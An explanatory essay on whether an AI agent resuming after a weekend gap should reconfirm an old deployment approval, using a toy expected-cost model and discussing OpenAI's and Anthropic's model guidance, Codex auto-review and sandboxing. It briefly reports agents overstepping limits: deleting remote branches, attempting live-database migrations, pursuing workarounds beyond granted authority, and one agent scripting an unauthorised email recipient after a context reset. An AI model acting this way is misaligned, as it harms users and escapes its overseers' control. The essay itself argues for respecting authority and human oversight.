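An agent that resumes on Monday and knows that 64 hours have passed can proceed with Friday's instruction, check for itself whether anything has changed, ask the principal, or stop. *Reconfirmation* means asking the principal whether an earlier instruction or approval still stands.

The best response depends on what happened over the weekend. If the only change is a harmless log entry, the agent should proceed. If it finds the security flaw, it should ask, because the manager may not know about it. If the customer has cancelled, the agent will probably find out only by asking. If the approval system shows that the manager withdrew approval, the agent should stop and report that it has stopped. At 09:00 the agent doesn't know which of these has happened, so it must decide whether to ask without knowing whether the answer will matter.

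### What a question is worth

A simple model, with made-up figures for illustration, can help with that decision. A change is relevant here if it would make the deployment a mistake. As before, the chance of at least one relevant change in a gap of length *t* is *p* = 1 − e^(−rt), where *r* is the average rate of such changes.

Let *H* be the harm from deploying after such a change, and *C* the cost of asking, which includes the manager's time and the delay. If asking would always prevent the harm, it pays when

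pH > C.

This calculation resembles the earlier one about the agent's own deliberation, except that asking also takes somebody else's time. Suppose such a change happens once every 100 hours on average, more often than in the earlier examples, and asking costs $20. Over 64 hours, *p* is about 0.47. The agent should proceed if the harm would be $10, because proceeding then loses about $5 on average, but it should ask if the harm would be $5,000, because the average loss is then more than $2,000.

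The agent may also have a status check that takes almost no time or effort. Suppose the check misses one change in ten and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that something has changed falls to about 0.08. The calculation is the same as for an agent that watched all weekend and noticed nothing.

| Harm if something has changed | Average loss, no check | Response | Average loss after a clean check | Response |
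|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | Proceed | $1 | Proceed |
| $200 | $95 | Ask | $16 | Proceed |
| $5,000 | $2,364 | Ask | $411 | Ask |

The clean status check changes the decision only when $200 is at risk. If $10 is at stake, a question that costs $20 is never worth asking, however long the gap. If $5,000 is at stake and there is no status check, the question is worth asking once the gap reaches 24 minutes.

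If the check finds a change, the agent should not proceed, because the check raises no false alarms. But the check helps only if the agent runs it, and in Santos-Grueiro's tests, models with a status tool often failed to run it.

### Where the model fails

Nobody knows the rate of change, but a rough guess is often enough. With $5,000 at stake and no check, asking is worthwhile if such changes happen more than about once every 22 months. The $200 case is more sensitive to the guess, because at the earlier rate of one change every 25 days, the average loss from proceeding is about $20, the same as the cost of asking.

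Repeating the check will also probably miss the same kinds of change. If the manager withdrew approval by telling a colleague, for example, the same query will miss it every time. A second clean check would lower the 8% chance of a change to below 1% only if the misses were random. An agent that does ask should therefore mention what it has already checked, so that the manager can think about everything else.

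The model is of little use when the harm has no clear upper limit. If the deployment might destroy the only copy of the customers' records, any figure for *H* would be a guess. If *H* were $10 million, asking would be worthwhile after a gap of less than a second, so the length of the interruption would hardly matter. A designer would do better to make the agent ask before every such action.

Authority doesn't fit into the model because no benefit can outweigh a manager's refusal. If the manager has withdrawn approval for a release, the agent may not deploy it, even if deploying would earn the company $1 million. The agent also has to wait if the manager wrote "wait for my word", even when only $10 is at stake. The calculation applies only while the agent has good grounds to believe that it still has permission, which is roughly what agency law requires of human agents.

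### Too many questions

The model also treats each question separately, but asking too often can make later questions less useful. OpenAI (2025) warned that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. The warning appears in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its AI models should behave. Suppose the manager has seen so many questions that they now catch a problem only one time in ten. Asking about the $200 risk without a status check would then prevent $9.50 of harm on average instead of $95, which is less than the $20 cost of asking.

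OpenAI's experience with its coding agent Codex gives an idea of how often requests for permission are approved. By default, Codex can act freely only inside a restricted area called a *sandbox*, and must ask the user before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent answers these requests. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user. The second agent approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

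If people would have made the same decisions, they would have approved the action in about 99% of the interruptions. At a hypothetical $20 per question, 720 questions would cost $14,400, or about $2,060 for each action the user stopped. If each answer took ten minutes and Codex waited every time, it would wait 120 hours for 720 questions, compared with half an hour for three.

Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent requests frustrate users, who then switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Asking too often can therefore leave an agent with less oversight than asking rarely. That is risky, judging by incidents Anthropic has logged internally. Its agents have deleted remote code branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and have attempted to run migrations on a live database. Anthropic has also introduced a mode in which other models decide whether to approve actions.

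These figures are about actions outside a sandbox, however, and asking again may be more worthwhile for old approvals. The second agent denied about 1% of requests, whereas in the illustration the chance that a change over the weekend invalidates the approval is 47%, or 8% after a clean check. A second agent may not help much with an old approval. If it sees only the transcript, it will have no more reason to doubt Friday's approval than the agent planning to deploy.

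### Cheaper ways to ask

An agent can reduce the cost by putting several questions in one message. Suppose $15 of the $20 comes from interrupting the manager and $5 from thinking about the answer. Four separate questions would cost $80, and one message with all four would cost $35. But the manager might approve a long list without reading it, so the agent should ask about anything dangerous separately.

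The agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* describes a method in which the agent sends a request to the user's phone, continues with other tasks, and takes the sensitive action only if the user approves. Auth0 sells software for this. The method reduces the agent's waiting time, but the manager still has to read and answer as many requests. The new approval can also become outdated if the agent shuts down again before using it.

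Asking is often easiest before the interruption. At 17:00 on Friday, the manager was already thinking about the release, and the agent could have asked, "If the tests don't finish tonight, should I still deploy on Monday?" The agent only needed to foresee that the tests might run late, not that there would be a restart. A yes on Friday would have shown that the manager didn't mind a delay, but it would not have covered a security flaw that nobody knew about yet.

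The manager can also set an expiry time in the instruction, such as "Deploy by 20:00 on Friday, and after that ask me first." This would be a useful backup to telling the agent to deploy only if the customer still wants the release, since the customer might cancel without anyone recording it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec required a time limit of this kind for autonomous work. The model and the user had to agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which set out what the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause for approval. Each scope had to include a "shutdown timer", after which the model would stop acting until someone confirmed a new scope. In OpenAI's example, a model booking a business trip proposes to finish within 24 hours. If the release manager had agreed to the same limit on Friday, the agent would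 have had to ask again on Monday, however little was at stake.

OpenAI was more lenient about instructions in a conversation. If a model couldn't tell whether the user had changed the subject, it was supposed to assume the earlier context still applied, if that was plausible. It could use the time between messages as a clue.

Tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages had no authority by default, although a user could delegate some to them. So if an agent hears from another agent, or reads in its own notes, that the manager approved version 2.3, it has evidence of an approval but not the approval itself. Any sub-agents also had to stay within the scope of the original permission and obey later orders to stop.

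For irreversible actions, OpenAI told models to prepare for the plan failing or the system shutting down partway through. They could save a backup, do a trial run, or write down what they had done and how to reverse it. OpenAI also told models to prefer actions they themselves could easily undo.

OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar overall. One change is that users can now explicitly override the default rule about controlling side effects, which only OpenAI could change before.

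The new version also tells models not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's example is about someone who might regret sending an angry email, but the principle also applies to old approvals. An agent still has to ask the manager to renew an expired approval, even if it is confident the manager would agree.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. An agent with good judgment could go ahead with a harmless task after a long interruption and ask about a dangerous one after a short interruption. A timer that makes the agent ask again after a set period can't distinguish between these tasks, but it works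 even when the agent's judgment is poor.

According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Claude Code must by default ask before it changes code or systems. Anthropic also gives a more consequential example, in which an agent finds that a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations before the agent makes them.

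Claude Code, Codex and similar products store lasting approvals that can conflict with a model's guidance. An agent whose agreed time has run out should ask before running the deployment command, even if the product still lets it run the command.

### Asking when the task changes

An agent may need to ask again even if no time has passed. Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that agents can keep pursuing a legitimate goal through workarounds that exceed the authority they had for the original task. Soto proposes that the system around the agent should reauthorise the work whenever the task changes materially. That way, the decision doesn't depend on an agent that is trying to finish the task.

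Suppose the deployment server is down on Monday, and the agent could deploy through another route using an administrator's credential. It would still be deploying version 2.3, but it would need a new approval because the manager never approved that access. If Friday's approval covered any of three servers, the agent could switch between them without asking again.

Somebody has to decide which changes are material, and an agent that treats every new step as material will soon ask too many questions. A reasonable minimum might be to ask again when the new approach needs access that nobody granted, or affects people the manager had no reason to consider.

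Losing context could be another reason to ask again. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, recommends treating the first turn after a reset or compaction as a new session for permissions. The system would reload the task and its permission before letting the agent use any tools. Zava cites an October 2026 OpenAI report about an agent that took up an unrelated, malicious task after its context was reset partway through its original one. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email but never ran them.

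Reloading permission doesn't interrupt the manager, so the system can do it after every reset, provided it reads the current permission and not a copy saved on Friday. A simple pause might not set off either trigger. If the agent resumed on Monday with its full transcript and the same task, the only reason to ask again would be the time that had passed.

### When nobody can answer

Suppose the agent asks the manager at 09:00, but she is on a flight until 14:00. The agent should not take her silence as approval, since she may not have seen the question. It can look for someone else with the authority to decide, such as the head of engineering, and do any permitted work that is easy to undo. A colleague who replies "she was fine with it on Friday" is only repeating what the agent already knew.

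If nobody with authority is available, the agent has to compare the expected loss from acting now with the cost of waiting. After a clean status check, deploying with $5,000 at stake loses $411 on average. If waiting until 14:00 would cost $100, the agent should wait. If waiting would cost $2,000, it should deploy, provided it has good reason to believe that Friday's approval covers a deployment on Monday.

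If the approval has expired, the agent should wait even though this costs $2,000. That may be a bad result for the company, but the manager can prevent it by saying, "If you can't reach me by noon, go ahead." The agent could then treat the manager's silence as permission because the manager has told it to.

### When stopping does harm

Waiting can be dangerous if the task is half finished. Suppose the machine crashed with version 2.3 on half of the servers, and the mixture of versions is corrupting customers' orders at a cost of $500 an hour. Waiting five hours for the manager would cost $2,500. The agent might be able to finish the deployment, restore the old version, or take the affected servers out of use. It should favour a permitted option that stops the damage and is easy to undo, and tell the manager what it did.

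If the manager has withdrawn approval, the agent must not finish the deployment just because half of it is done. Restoring the old version may require permission too, so the manager should give that permission along with the original approval, for example by adding, "If you have to stop partway, put the old version back."

Asking before starting is also much cheaper. An hour's wait at 09:00 may cost almost nothing, but the same wait halfway through this deployment costs $500. An agent should therefore ask any questions it can foresee before it takes the first step that would be hard to reverse. If an unexpected question comes up later, a backup and a tested way to restore the old version let the agent return to a safe state while it waits.

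### When there is a deadline

A deadline makes waiting more expensive, but it doesn't extend the agent's permission. Suppose the company will owe the customer $1,000 if version 2.3 isn't live by noon, and the manager's flight still lands at 14:00. If Friday's approval covers Monday and the status check is clean, deploying with $5,000 at stake loses $411 on average, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should deploy. With $50,000 at stake, the average loss is about $4,100, and the company would do better to pay the penalty. If the approval has expired, the agent should let the deadline pass either way.

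More often, the manager is just busy. The agent should then ask as soon as it has run its quick checks, and say when it needs an answer and what it will do without one. If it spends the morning preparing the servers and asks at 11:55, the manager has five minutes to decide instead of nearly three hours, and will be under pressure to say yes.
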